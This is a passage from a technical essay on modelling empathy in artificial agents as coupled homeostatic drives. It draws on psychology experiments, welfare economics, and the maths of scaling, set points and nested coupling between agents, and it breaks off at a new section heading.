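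Defenders of egoism replied that walking out of the room may not end the distress. Someone who feels strongly for Elaine may expect to keep thinking about her, and then helping is the only effective way to feel better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of walking away from your mother when she is in grave distress. On this view, both theories predict the high figure in the top right of the table.

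Stocks, Lishner and Decker (2009), in *Altruism or psychological escape*, tested the reply by varying how easily people expected to stop thinking about the victim. In both experiments, people who felt empathy helped more even when they expected this to be easy. However, the first experiment also suggested that wanting to escape thoughts of the victim may be a separate motive for helping.

Cialdini, Brown and colleagues raised a different objection in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997). They proposed that the conditions that produce empathy also blur the boundary between self and other, so that people who help are partly helping themselves. In one of their three studies, 90 students thought about a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative who had just been evicted, and chose among seven levels of help, beginning with none. Empathic concern no longer predicted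 helping once the researchers accounted for how much "oneness" the students felt with the person. Batson and colleagues criticised the methods and ran two further studies, in which empathy again had a clear effect. It is also unclear what "oneness" means, since a person can feel close to a sister, and say "we" of the two of them, without believing that the sister's eviction has happened to herself.

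Cialdini and colleagues also objected to Batson's method of eliminating selfish motives one at a time. Ruling out guilt in one experiment and sadness in another doesn't show that both were absent in a third. Some selfish motives are also hard to exclude. In some experiments, Batson's team took great care to convince participants that nobody would learn if they refused to help, but someone who believes that God is watching would still expect God to know.

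The link between empathy and helping is fairly secure. McAuliffe and colleagues replicated it in 2018 in a preregistered study of 680 people. Why empathy leads to helping is still open, although the simplest egoistic explanation, that people help just to escape an unpleasant sight, fits the evidence poorly.

### Whether a coupled agent would leave

The same test is easy to apply to an agent whose drive is known. Suppose an agent's coupled drive D is its own squared deviation plus w times its partner's squared deviation, with w at 0.5. If the agent is at its set point and its partner has a deviation of 2, D is 2. Helping would bring the partner to its set point but use half a unit of the agent's energy, lowering D to 0.25. The agent could also leave permanently without using any energy, but the partner's need would not change.

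Helping earns 1.75. What leaving earns depends on how the program computes the partner's term when the partner is out of sight. With γ at 0.9, the possibilities include:

| Partner's term after the agent leaves | Return from leaving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stays equal to the partner's true drive | 0 | Help |
| Drops to zero at once | 2 | Leave |
| Halves at each step | 1.82 | Leave |
| Falls by a tenth at each step | 1.05 | Help |

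An agent whose partner term drops to zero when the partner is out of sight behaves like the women who cared little for Elaine and could go home. With the same coupling weight, an agent whose partner term stays at its true value behaves like those who cared a lot. When the term fades slowly, patience makes leaving more attractive. With γ at 0.99, the last row rises to 1.83, and the agent does better to leave and wait for the term to fade.

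The critic's conclusion that the agent will find an easier way to lower its drive than helping is therefore true of some coupled agents and false of others. In Yoshida and Man's main experiments, the simulation supplies the Partner's true energy at every step, so the Possessor gains nothing by moving away. In the variant with inferred energy, the Partner's expression is always visible, so the Possessor can't lose sight of it. A robot that judged a person's condition by camera could. If its designer computed the drive only from what was in view, the robot could lower it by turning away. One remedy is for the robot to keep estimating the person's condition when they are out of view, based on what usually happens to someone in need. An unseen partner gets hungrier, so the coupled drive of a robot that predicted this would rise after it left.

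A second way to lower the drive without acting is to let somebody else help. In 1988 Batson and colleagues led people to expect an opportunity to save another participant from electric shocks, then took it away from half of them. People who felt empathy were in a better mood if the threat to the other person had gone, even when it had been removed by chance. The coupled agent also benefits regardless of who helps. If a third agent feeds the partner, D falls from 2 to 0 and the first agent saves the half unit of energy it would have spent helping. An agent with a bonus for each PASS would gain nothing from this rescue, and might do better if the partner kept needing food.

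### What the drive is about

Some philosophers would say that the critic has misunderstood what makes a motive selfish. Everyone acts on their own motives, but it doesn't follow that those motives are about themselves. Batson and Shaw similarly argue that even if people are always pleased to reach their goals, the pleasure can be a consequence of reaching a goal rather than the goal itself.

May (2011), in *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism*, offers a usable criterion based on who has to benefit for a desire to be satisfied. He calls that person an *essential beneficiary*. In one of his examples, Nate sees a stranger trapped under a car and wants to be the one who helps her. May considers this desire altruistic because, although it mentions Nate, it can be satisfied only if the stranger benefits. In another example, Milhouse wants to kiss Lisa whether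 she likes it or not, and only he has to benefit, even though the desire mentions her.

May's criterion distinguishes between similar ways of constructing the coupled drive. A weighted sum with a positive w, like the joint distance, is zero only when both agents are at their set points, so each is an essential beneficiary. If the coupling instead alters the agent's own internal state, the drive can reach zero while the partner starves, because the agent can overeat instead of helping. A term that vanishes when the partner is out of sight fails the criterion in the same way. In both cases, the agent minimises only a signal that usually accompanies the partner's need.

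The counter-argument holds for a weighted sum computed from the partner's true condition, at least as a description of the objective, but it does not show that the agent itself wants the partner to be well. On May's account, the other's benefit must be part of what the desire represents, and the "affective" Possessor has no input it could use to represent the Partner's condition. The other-regarding objective is in the training program rather than in the agent.

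### Coupled states and welfare bonuses

Sanyal doesn't claim to have built an empathic agent, and says so explicitly. The claim is that routing a partner's distress through the agent's own regulation differs from adding a bonus for the partner's welfare:

score = own score + β × partner's welfare

where β sets the size of the bonus. The two can certainly agree. Suppose an agent's score depends only on its coupled distress, d(self) + λ × d(partner), and less distress is always better. In a single choice between certain outcomes, it then ranks its options exactly as an agent would that minimised its own distress and received a separate bonus of λ for each unit of distress its partner was spared.

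In Sanyal's task with one item of food, a bonus for the partner's energy can have the same effect on the agent's choice as a coupled drive. Without coupling, passing the food scores 0.400 less than eating it. With λ at 0.95, passing scores 0.077 more, so coupling raises its relative score by 0.477. Passing leaves the partner's energy at 0.44 instead of 0.19. A bonus of about 1.9 times the partner's energy would change the relative score by the same amount, and any bonus above 1.6 times would make an uncoupled agent pass the food.

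Coupled states and a separate bonus can lead to different choices when the score is a curved function of the sum. Suppose λ is 1 and an agent faces two gambles. In the first, a coin toss decides whether both agents end up with a distress of 0.4 or neither does. In the second, it decides which of the two ends up with 0.4 while the other has none. An agent with a separate bonus squares each distress and then adds the results, so it expects a score of 0.16 from either gamble. An agent with coupled states adds the distresses before squaring, which makes joint distress especially bad. It expects 0.32 from the first gamble and 0.16 from the second, so it will avoid the first.

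A coupled drive and an ordinary bonus also fail differently. In Sanyal's task, 0.458 of the partner's 0.477 influence on the decision comes through the agent's valence and arousal. Holding those two quantities fixed would remove nearly all of that influence but leave an ordinary bonus intact. The breakdown of the score also counts against reading the agent as concerned for its partner. At λ = 0.95, valence and the energy-budget error still slightly favour eating, and passing wins because it leaves the agent less aroused. This closely resembles helping to reduce one's own distress, though "arousal" here is just the name of a variable.

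Yoshida and Man describe coupling states, but their equation adds drives. This is the safer design, because a helper that fully shared its partner's condition would sometimes be too weak to help. In their field world, an agent whose energy is below −0.7 can't move. If half of an injured partner's energy deficit were added to the helper's own, a partner at −0.7 would bring a helper at −0.4 down to −0.75, and neither could move. With added drives, the helper's energy stays at −0.4 and it can still fetch food.

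### Whether a helper needs needs of its own

Some of the researchers behind this work believe that a machine can't care about others unless something is at stake for the machine itself. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) proposed building robots with soft, damageable bodies, which the robots would have to keep within safe limits. They hoped that such a robot would have its own reason to care about what it does. Christov-Moore and colleagues (2023), including Man and Damasio, extended the idea to empathy in *Preventing antisocial robots*. They warned that machines that can recognise and display emotion but have no affect could behave like sociopaths. They compared such machines to people with psychopathy, who often understand what others feel without sharing it, and proposed making machines vulnerable as a safeguard.

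The argument needs a link between having needs and helping others with theirs, and the formalism doesn't supply one. Take away the Possessor's own drive and reward it only for reductions in the Partner's:

r = d(partner) before the step − d(partner) after it

This agent loses nothing by helping, so it passes food whenever the Partner would benefit, and w does not have to exceed a threshold. The Possessor had a reason to eat the food instead because it had needs of its own. Hunger also reduced helping in Pozo and colleagues' mice, so vulnerability can reduce the helping it is supposed to secure.

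Results from Yoshida and Man suggest the same thing. They define a vulnerable body as one whose condition affects its ability to look after itself, so that regulation gets harder as the body deteriorates. Only the field world has bodies like this. In the food-sharing and grid worlds, low energy doesn't impair a Possessor's ability to eat, walk or pass food until the run ends, yet coupled Possessors still learned to help.

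A helper whose body can fail does benefit from having needs of its own. In the food-sharing world, a Possessor rewarded only for the Partner's condition could pass at every step and never eat. If it started at High, it would starve after about twenty steps on average. The run would then end with the Partner at High, so the Possessor would lose no reward by dying. A drive of its own keeps the helper alive to go on helping, but a reward that took account of what happens to the Partner after the Possessor's death would do the same. A machine that runs on mains electricity and has engineers to repair it may need neither.

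The way the Possessor learns to interpret the Partner provides a better argument for vulnerability. The Possessor trains on its own energy levels and the expressions that go with them, so it needs an internal state of its own. This training helped in the grid world. When coupled Possessors also observed the Partner's expression, or the energy inferred from it, the pair lasted about 2,600 to 2,800 steps on average with a trained interpreter and 1,100 to 1,200 with a random, untrained one. When coupled Possessors observed neither, the difference was smaller and less certain, at about 2,150 steps against 1,630. But the training requires only examples of energy levels paired with expressions. A designer could collect those from other agents, or from people who report how they feel, and use them to train a machine that has no needs of its own.

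If caring requires feeling, a machine with a coupled drive may help others without caring about them. Man and Damasio's proposal is partly about feeling, but the experiments with coupled agents measure which agents get fed, so they can't test whether the helper cares.

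## Whose set points, on what scale, and measured how

So far, the helper and its partner have had the same kind of body. Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same energy scale and set point, and Sanyal gave both a scale from 0 to 1 with a common set point. A machine and a person don't match in this way, so the designer has to decide which of the person's variables to include, what units and set points to use, and how steeply the drive should rise away from those set points. The designer then has to find a way to measure the variables. These decisions determine whom the machine helps and when it stops helping.

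### Units and the coupling weight

Suppose a care robot records its own battery charge and a person's energy reserves as fractions of their full amounts. Both are 0.2 below their set points, so with squared drives, each drive is 0.04. Replacing the person's monitor with one that reports percentages changes their deviation to 20 and their drive to 400. The person is no hungrier, but their term in the coupled drive is now 10,000 times larger, so the robot will drain its battery to give them even slight relief. To restore the earlier behaviour, the designer would have to cut w from 0.5 to 0.00005.

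The same problem arises with real monitors. American laboratories report blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre and British ones in millimoles per litre. One millimole per litre is about 18 milligrams per decilitre, so a squared drive is about 324 times larger in the American unit.

Rescaling both agents' drives by the same factor does no harm because it preserves their ratio. This is why Yoshida and Man could multiply every reward in the grid world by 100 without affecting how the Possessor shares. The weight w sets how much one drive counts relative to the other, so its value can't be interpreted without knowing how both drives are scaled.

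Economists have argued about a similar problem since at least 1932, when Lionel Robbins argued that nobody can observe another person's satisfaction, so there is no scientific basis for claiming that one person gains more than another. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that everyone makes such comparisons, for example when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket, and that these judgements can be meaningful even when they are wrong. He accepts that people's utilities can be added only if they are in the same units. The problem would disappear if everyone had the same utility function, since I could then work out what you would gain from something by asking what I would gain from it. Yoshida and Man gave the agents in their simulation the same utility function.

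Harsanyi also separates comparisons of *levels* (who is worse off) from comparisons of *differences* (who would gain more), and cites Amartya Sen for the point that either might be possible without the other. The weighted sum requires only comparisons of differences. If the designer adds 10 to every value of the partner's drive, the 10 cancels when the agent subtracts the drive after a step from the drive before it. The joint distance also requires comparisons of levels, because a constant added under the root changes how much each further unit adds to the distance.

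A designer can't use the person's choices to find the scale that the coupling requires. Harsanyi explains that choices between gambles reveal the relative sizes of one person's own gains. Someone who would rather toss a coin for a meal than for a blanket, for example, gains more from the meal. Enough of these choices would trace the whole curve of that person's utility, but they would fit equally well if every value on the curve were twice as large. Doubling the curve has the same effect as doubling w.

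The philosopher Jake Nebel describes a different approach, from John Broome's book *Weighing Goods*. Broome holds that when we judge that a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another, we are already making the comparison between people. A designer who accepts this can choose w by starting from trades that the robot ought to make, without first finding a common scale.

Suppose the designer thinks the robot should let its charge fall from 0.2 to 0.5 below its set point in order to warm a person from two degrees below normal to one. The robot's drive rises by 0.21 and the person's falls by 3, so w must be at least 0.07. At that value, warming the person by the last degree lowers the person's weighted drive by 0.07, so the robot will let its charge fall from 0.2 to only about 0.33 below the set point. Given the shape of the drive, the designer's judgement about one trade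 determines all the others.

### Putting two bodies on one scale

A designer may prefer a general rule to a judgement about trades. One candidate divides each agent's deviation by the largest deviation it can survive, so that 0 is the set point and 1 is the limit of survival. The grid world follows this rule, since both agents' episodes end at an energy of −1 or 1. But the rule makes a flat battery as bad as a person's death. If the robot had w = 0.5 and a resource that helped both equally on this scale, but too little for both, it would leave itself, say, 30 per cent of the way to a flat battery and the person 60 per cent of the way to dying.

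Another rule divides each deviation by how much that variable usually varies in that person, so it gives less weight to people whose condition is unstable. If blood sugar usually swings by 40 units in a person with untreated diabetes and by 10 in someone else, the robot would treat their needs as equal only when the first person's deviation was four times as large.

Keramati and Gutkin's reading of drive as surprise, proposed for single animals, looks more promising because it removes the units. Changing from fractions to percentages multiplies a probability density by the same factor everywhere, so the surprise, −ln p, shifts by a constant that cancels in the reward. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the surprise of a deviation x is x²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so this method also divides by usual variation. Taking σ from a healthy population would deal with the diabetic's case. But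 a robot doesn't belong to a species that evolved to keep its battery at a certain charge, so somebody has to make up its probabilities. Yoshida and Man did this for High and Low in the food-sharing world. If they had chosen 0.99 and 0.01 for the Partner instead of 0.95 and 0.05, raising it from Low to High would have lowered its drive by 4.60 instead of 2.94, as if w had risen from 0.5 to 0.78.

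One could instead tie the drive to the chance of survival, an interpretation that Yoshida and colleagues mention. A given loss would then mean the same for every living partner, but suffering that is rarely fatal, such as the extreme pain of a kidney stone, would count for almost nothing.

Even with a perfect scale for each variable, the total drive depends on how many variables the robot monitors. For example, two patients might each be 2 units from their set points in temperature, hydration and blood sugar. If the robot monitors one of these variables in the first patient and all three in the second, it computes drives of 4 and 12 and gives the second patient more attention.

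Harsanyi thought that philosophers had exaggerated the difficulty of comparing ordinary pleasures and calamities. He found comparisons much harder for cultural enjoyments, such as other people's delight in abstract art that the observer does not enjoy. Hunger and cold are therefore easy cases for a coupled drive, and success with them is weak evidence that the method would work for a person's other interests.

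### The drive's shape as a rule for sharing

Suppose the robot can feed either one person whose deviation is 4 or several people whose deviations are 1 each, and each person it feeds gets one unit of food. If it weights everyone equally, whom it feeds depends on the power to which the designer raises each deviation.

| Power | Reward for one unit at deviation 4 | Reward for one unit at deviation 1 | Mild cases that balance one severe case |
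|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 175 | 1 | 175 |

With a power of 1, the robot relieves as many units of need as it can, regardless of who has them. With squared deviations, it favours the worse off, but eight mild cases still outweigh the severe one. As the power rises, the robot comes closer to judging a society by the position of its worst-off members, a rule that Harsanyi attributes to John Rawls. Keramati and Gutkin introduced the exponents to match how rats work for food, but in a drive that covers several people, the exponents also define what counts as a fair distribution.

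Squaring doesn't always favour the worse off, either. Suppose a sick person has a deviation of 4 but absorbs only half of what they eat, and a healthy person has a deviation of 3. One unit of food lowers the sick person's squared drive by 3.75 and the healthy person's by 5, so the robot feeds the healthy person. With fourth powers, the reductions are about 106 and 65, so the robot feeds the sick person.

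The designer must also decide whether drive should rise when a variable is above its set point as well as below it. Yoshida and Man's continuous drive is two-sided. A meal for a Partner already at its set point raises the Partner's scaled drive by 1, which lowers the Possessor's reward by 0.5. Sanyal's distress measure is one-sided, so overfeeding a partner doesn't increase it. A drive for blood sugar should be two-sided because blood sugar can be dangerously high or low, while a one-sided drive suits a battery.

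Neither version penalizes the agent for taking what the partner has above its set point. Suppose the agent is 2 units short, the partner has 1 unit too many, and w is 0.5. If the agent takes the surplus unit for itself, a one-sided drive gives it a reward of 3. A two-sided drive gives it 3.5, because removing the surplus also counts as helping the partner. That may be acceptable for food, but a robot with a set point for its owner's savings would have a reason to take any money above that point.

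Drive need not rise equally steeply on both sides of a set point, but in Keramati and Gutkin's formula it does. They remark that an organism can't recover once its body temperature passes 45 °C, which for a human is 8 degrees above normal. People have recovered from temperatures 8 degrees below normal, yet a symmetric squared drive gives both states a value of 64.

### What the partner needs and what the partner wants

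A hunger striker drinks water and refuses food. After some days, the deviation in their energy is 3, and one unit of food would lower their squared drive by 5. The calculation doesn't include their refusal. A robot that can only offer food will keep offering it, but one that also prepares their drinks could earn the reward by dissolving sugar in the water. The calculation would also omit a patient's refusal of a blood transfusion on religious grounds. In both cases, the set point correctly describes what the body needs, but the person has decided not to meet that need.

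Economic utility avoids this problem because it represents preferences. A person who prefers to keep fasting has a higher utility without the food. The drive was meant to be independent of preferences so that it could explain where they come from, and this is its main advantage in modelling a single animal. When an agent's drive is coupled to its partner's, however, this independence allows the agent to override what the partner prefers.

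The designer could add a penalty for acting against a refusal. With w = 1 and squared drives, one unit of food is worth 2x − 1 to a robot whose partner has a deviation of x, so a penalty of 9 protects a hunger striker only until their deviation passes 5. Squaring the drive gives priority to the worst off, but it also makes their refusals the easiest to override, even though a hunger striker's or dying patient's refusal matters most to them when their need is greatest. With a linear drive, each unit is worth 1 at any deviation, so a penalty of more than 1 per unit would always hold.

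Alternatively, the person could choose their own set points and lower the one for energy while they fast. The robot would then leave them alone, but it would fail to react if they collapsed. It could also earn reward by persuading the person to lower a set point. If their energy is 2 and their set point is 5, persuading them that 3 is enough lowers the drive from 9 to 1, just as two units of food would.

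A third possibility is a rule that removes forbidden actions from the robot's choices, whatever their effect on the drive. The robot would then respect a refusal however far the person is from their set point. Someone must still decide, without help from the drive, whose refusals count, since a delirious patient or a small child may refuse water too.

### Interests without a set point

A prisoner may be warm, healthy and well fed. If the drive includes only bodily variables, the prisoner's drive is zero, and an agent coupled to it gains nothing by opening the door. The agent may even gain by keeping the door locked if people are less likely to get hurt indoors. Keramati and Gutkin's theory does not cover liberty or curiosity, and it leaves open how to treat rewards, including social ones, that are not tied to a regulatory system.

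Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?* (2019), extend the formula by treating goals as learned set points. They suggest that humans have set points for financial stability, moral worth and professional status as well as for hunger and thirst. A student who decides to become a lawyer sets a goal and then chooses actions that shorten the distance to it, without comparing every possible future. As evidence that income can have a set point, they cite taxi drivers who tend to stop work once they have earned a fixed amount, even when customers are plentiful. On this account, the hunger striker also deviates from a political or moral goal, and eating would increase that deviation.

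In an experiment by Juechems and colleagues, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants and were paid according to how many they had of the scarcer animal. Their choices depended on the number of animals on offer and on which kind they were short of. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in valuing options, tracked how far a choice restored the balance. Juechems and Summerfield concede that the animals were eventually converted into money. The payment rule also made balance profitable, so a person who cared only about money would have made much the same choices.

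They make two further concessions that matter more for a coupled agent. The desire for wealth doesn't always fade as wealth grows, and people do some things simply because they like them. One of their examples of the latter is a commuter doing a crossword. An agent that treated the empty squares as a deviation would fill them in for the commuter. Curiosity and play are valuable partly because the person closes the gap themselves, and a drive that records only the size of the gap doesn't register who closed it. Liberty is also difficult, because a designer who gave it a set point would have to decide how much is enough, and the robot would have no reason to protect any more than that.

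The need for company has better biological support. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated female mice from their cagemates for up to five days. The longer the isolation, the more time the mice spent together afterwards, and an hour of company satisfied the need built up over five days. The researchers found neurons in the hypothalamus that are active during isolation, and others that become active on reunion and inhibit the first group. Activating the isolation neurons made mice that already had company seek more contact. The mice also avoided the chamber where these neurons were activated, so the signal seems to be unpleasant, as expected of a drive.

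Activating one pathway from the isolation neurons suppressed eating, and isolated mice lost weight. This fits Keramati and Gutkin's formula, in which one need reduces the reward for meeting another. A coupled agent that monitors only energy would misread the weight loss and bring a lonely mouse food rather than company.

Liu and colleagues then investigated what the mice were sensing. Mice that could hear and smell their siblings through a perforated divider, but not touch them, later sought as much contact as mice kept entirely alone. Running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth reduced the need for company, but running through an unlined tunnel didn't. Soft touch inhibited more than 90 per cent of the isolation neurons and activated about 35 per cent of the reunion neurons. The need for company therefore has a regulatory system, but the variable it measures is at least partly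 touch. A robot that used such a signal to measure loneliness could lower the reading by providing a blanket instead of company.

The six strains of mice in the study also differed widely. FVB/NJ mice sought much more contact after isolation than BALB/c mice did, so a set point or slope taken from one strain would not fit the other.

### Set points that move

*Allostasis* is regulation by prediction and change. The body meets many needs before they arise, as when it adjusts blood pressure so that a person doesn't faint on standing up. Atzil and Barrett (2017), in *Social regulation of allostasis*, argue that complex social animals need a range of balanced states, which a fixed set point can't provide. Yoshida and colleagues note that the formula can accommodate a moving set point. They add that an agent with a fixed set point often behaves as if the set point moved, because the agent learns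 to prepare for disturbances.

Atzil and Barrett's main example, a caregiver looking after a newborn, is close to a coupled agent. Newborns can't keep themselves warm or fed, so caregivers regulate their bodies for them, and attuned parents correct even mild disturbances. Through this care, infants learn to interpret their own bodily signals and eventually to regulate themselves. Atzil and Barrett cite research on mothers with postnatal depression, who often provide good physical care but are less attuned to their children. These children develop differently socially, emotionally and cognitively. An agent coupled only to an infant's temperature and hunger would not detect this lack of attunement.

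Moving set points also raise the question of which one the agent should follow. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that a set point that adapts to experience could explain drug tolerance and addiction. Suppose a person's set point for a drug has risen from 0 to 5 and they have none in their body. A coupled agent that follows the new set point gets a reward of 9w for supplying one dose. Under the old set point, its reward for the same dose would be −w. Set points can also fall when people who have had too little for years come to expect less. An agent that followed their lowered set points would help them less the longer they had been deprived. But if the designer substitutes set points that would be better for these people, the agent is overruling them again.

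### Reading the partner's state

In the variant of Yoshida and Man's experiments where the Possessor must infer the Partner's energy, an agent's outward expression is a list of five numbers. A small neural network computes them from the agent's energy, using fixed random weights that are the same for both agents. The Possessor trains a second network, the *decoder*, to estimate its own energy from its own expression. It then applies the decoder to the Partner's expression and uses that estimate to compute the Partner's term in the coupled drive.

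The estimate is therefore part of the reward, so a decoder error changes what the Possessor learns to bring about as well as the information it has. The table compares trained decoders with untrained, randomly initialised ones by the average number of steps the pair survived in the grid world, over 20 runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Possessor | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
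|---|---|---|
| Coupled, also observes the decoded energy | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |
| Coupled, also observes the raw expression | 2,625 ± 499 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Coupled, observes neither | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Uncoupled, observes the decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Uncoupled, observes the raw expression | 356 ± 29 | 368 ± 31 |

Even with untrained decoders, whose readings were random, the pair survived three to five times as long as without coupling. Yoshida and Man didn't expect this and didn't see it in the food-sharing world. They suspect it has to do with energy being continuous in the grid world.

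The runs varied a great deal around these averages. With 20 runs, an interval of ±791 implies a standard deviation of about 1,700, which is larger than the average. Some of these runs must have lasted for thousands of steps while many others were short, so random decoders seem to have worked either very well or hardly at all.

A little algebra suggests why. Suppose that a decoder's estimate is as + b, where s is the Partner's true energy and a and b are constants. The estimated drive is then

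(as + b)² = a²(s + b/a)²

The Possessor behaves as if the coupling weight were a²w and the Partner's set point were −b/a. A random decoder with a small b puts the set point in nearly the right place. Its value of a will be wrong, and so will the weight, but feeding the Partner is so easy in the grid world that a wide range of weights leads to the same behaviour. If b is larger than a, this set point lies outside the range in which the Partner can live, and the Possessor will let it die or overfeed it. Real decoders are not linear, so this is only a rough explanation.

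Random errors do less damage than constant ones. If the reading fluctuates around the true value, the fluctuations raise the average squared drive by the same amount before and after each step, so the increase cancels in the reward. The fluctuations slow learning but don't change the goal.

Yoshida and Man think it reasonable to assume that animals of the same species express their states in the same way. Suppose instead that a stoical person shows half as much distress as the agents on which the decoder was trained, so that a is 0.5 in the equation. The robot then gives that person a quarter of the intended weight. If they also tend to look better than they feel, with b at 0.2, the robot will treat an energy of −0.4 as their set point and leave them there. Someone who exaggerates gets more than the intended weight, so deliberate exaggeration is an obvious way to exploit the robot. Harsanyi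 expected significant errors of this kind whenever we judge people whose cultural and social background is very different from our own.

The assumption fails completely between a machine and a human. A battery at 20 per cent produces no facial expression that the robot could compare with a hungry person's, so the robot's own states can't serve as training data. It could use people's reports of how they feel instead, but one person may rate the same hunger 7 out of 10 that another rates 4, and with squared drives the first report counts about three times as much as the second. To correct for this, the designer has to know how to compare the two people, the problem that Robbins thought had no scientific answer.

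## When agents are coupled to each other

In most of the examples so far, only one agent has a coupled drive. If both do, "the partner's drive" can mean either the partner's own hunger or its coupled drive, which already includes the first agent's hunger.

### The partner's need or the partner's distress

*First-order coupling* is Yoshida and Man's weighted sum, in which each agent adds only the other's own drive:

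D₁ = d₁ + w d₂

D₂ = d₂ + w d₁

*Nested coupling* adds the partner's coupled drive instead, so each agent's distress includes the other's distress about it:

D₁ = d₁ + w D₂

D₂ = d₂ + w D₁

Substituting the second of these equations into the first gives D₁ = d₁ + w d₂ + w² D₁, and therefore

D₁ = (d₁ + w d₂) / (1 − w²)

Suppose w is 0.5, the first agent is at its set point and the second has a drive of 3. With first-order coupling, the coupled drives are 1.5 and 3. With nested coupling, the first agent's 1.5 adds 0.75 to the second agent's drive, which adds 0.375 to the first agent's, and so on. The drives settle at 2 and 4.

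For two agents, nesting raises the level of distress but doesn't change the relative weights. When w is 0.5, the nested drive is 4/3 of the first-order drive, so the agent makes the same choices between feeding itself and feeding its partner. Bourlès, Bramoullé and Perez-Richet (2016), in *Altruism in Networks*, note the same equivalence for two people who care about each other's welfare. The level matters only when the agent also gets rewards that don't depend on D. If helping would lower the partner's drive by 3, the first agent's reward for helping is 1.5 with first-order coupling and 2 with nested coupling. Given the alternative of a task with a reward of 1.8, the agent would choose the task under first-order coupling but help its partner under nested coupling.

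A program may compute nested drives by updating each agent's drive from the other's drive at the previous step. This delays the reward for helping. If the first agent relieves its partner completely, it receives no reward on that step, 1.5 on the next, and the remaining 0.5 in shrinking amounts over later steps. A learning agent would have to work out which of its actions led to these rewards.

Economists came to these equations by studying families. Robert Barro and Gary Becker made altruism central to family economics in the mid-1970s, and others then asked what happens when parents and children each care how happy the other is. In *Games of Love and Hate*, Ray and Vohra (2020) repeat a warning that David Pearce gave in 1983. If each person's happiness equals the other's plus 1, the two equations have no solution. The equations for nested drives also have no solution at w = 1, unless neither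 agent has any need.

In Pearce's other case the weight is 2, and the equations have a solution, but an absurd one. For drives of 0 and 3, the formula gives coupled drives of −2 and −1. If the partner's own drive rises to 6, the first agent's coupled drive falls to −4, which earns it a reward of 2 because its partner got hungrier. Passing the distress back and forth step by step would never produce these numbers, since each round adds four times as much distress as the one before. A designer who used only the formula might not notice the mistake until the agents began to starve each other.

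Nonlinear couplings can amplify a small disturbance even without large weights. Vasquez and Weretka's *Affective empathy in non-cooperative games* models affective empathy as an automatic spread of emotion, with each player's utility depending on the other's. Ray and Vohra repeat Vasquez and Weretka's example in which each person's utility is the square root of the other's, so both utilities can be 0 or both can be 1. If the drives of two agents at their set points were coupled this way, a brief disturbance of 0.01 would grow to 0.1, then 0.32, and eventually settle at 1. Each agent would then have a drive of 1 only because the other did, even though neither had an unmet need.

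### Larger groups

For more than two agents, let W be a table of weights in which row i, column j holds the weight that agent i gives to agent j's coupled drive, with zeros on the diagonal. Writing d and D for the lists of own and coupled drives, nested coupling is D = d + WD, so

D = (I − W)⁻¹ d = d + Wd + W²d + …

where I is the identity matrix. The term Wd contains the needs of each agent's partners, and W²d those of its partners' partners, including the agent itself. The sum is finite only if the rounds eventually die away. In matrix terms, the largest eigenvalue of W, ignoring its sign, must be below 1. Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, explain the condition by imagining that everyone slightly misjudges how well the others are doing and then reassesses again and again. Below 1 the mistakes shrink, and above 1 they can grow without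 limit.

Two agents with weights a and b meet the condition if ab is below 1, so one weight can be 3 if the other is 0.3. It makes sense for the condition to depend on the product, because measuring one agent's drive in different units multiplies one weight and divides the other by the same factor, leaving the product unchanged. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) studies such systems using "dominant-diagonal" matrices. For drives, the test is whether some choice of units makes the weights in every row add up to less than 1. Heifetz and colleagues remark that for two people this requires both weights to be below 1, but their own definition allows rescaling, so only the product has to be below 1.

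If N agents all give each other the weight w, each round multiplies a distress that they all share by w(N − 1), so this number has to stay below 1. Yoshida and Man's weight of 0.5 is safe for a pair and already fails for three. With w at 0.25, the limit comes at five agents:

| Agents | w(N − 1) | Coupled drive if every own drive is 1 | Effective weight on each partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.25 |
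| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | no solution | no solution |

The last column gives the effective weight on a partner's own drive relative to the agent's own, which is w/(1 − w(N − 2)). It rises because a partner's need also affects the agent indirectly, by distressing the other agents. With three agents, for example, D₁ = 1.2 d₁ + 0.4 d₂ + 0.4 d₃, so the effective weight is 0.4/1.2, or one third.

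This can change what an agent does. Suppose its deviation is 2, its partner's is 6, drives are squared, and it has one unit of food. Eating the food lowers its own drive by 3, and passing it lowers the partner's by 11. At a weight of 0.25, passing counts for 2.75, so the agent eats. If a third agent joins them, passing counts for 3.67 relative to the same 3, so the agent passes the food, even if the newcomer is well fed and never does anything. Under first-order coupling, the newcomer's arrival would make no difference.

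The weights also spread along chains. If A has a weight of 0.5 on B's coupled drive, and B has 0.5 on C's, then A has a weight of 0.25 on C. Bourlès and colleagues find that people who care about their friends' overall welfare end up caring about their friends' friends, but people who care only about their friends' private welfare do not necessarily do so. Even then, money can move along the chain, because a rich person supports a friend who passes some of it on. Heifetz and colleagues doubt that the formula always describes caring about overall welfare well, since it assumes that A calculates effects on C, and A may not know that C exists. The doubt also applies to a learning agent, unless it can observe how C's condition changes B's.

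A designer can create nested coupling by accident. In Yoshida and Man's experiments, the Partner's outward expression depends only on its energy, but a parent's face also shows worry about a child. Suppose a robot gives a weight of 0.5 to the distress it reads in the parent, and the parent gives the same weight to the child's distress. If the robot also counts the child as a partner with a weight of 0.5, the child's total weight is 0.75 (0.5 directly and 0.25 through the parent), more than the parent's. To avoid counting the child twice, the designer would have to separate the parent's own need from the parent's worry, and a face may not show the difference.

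### Several helpers

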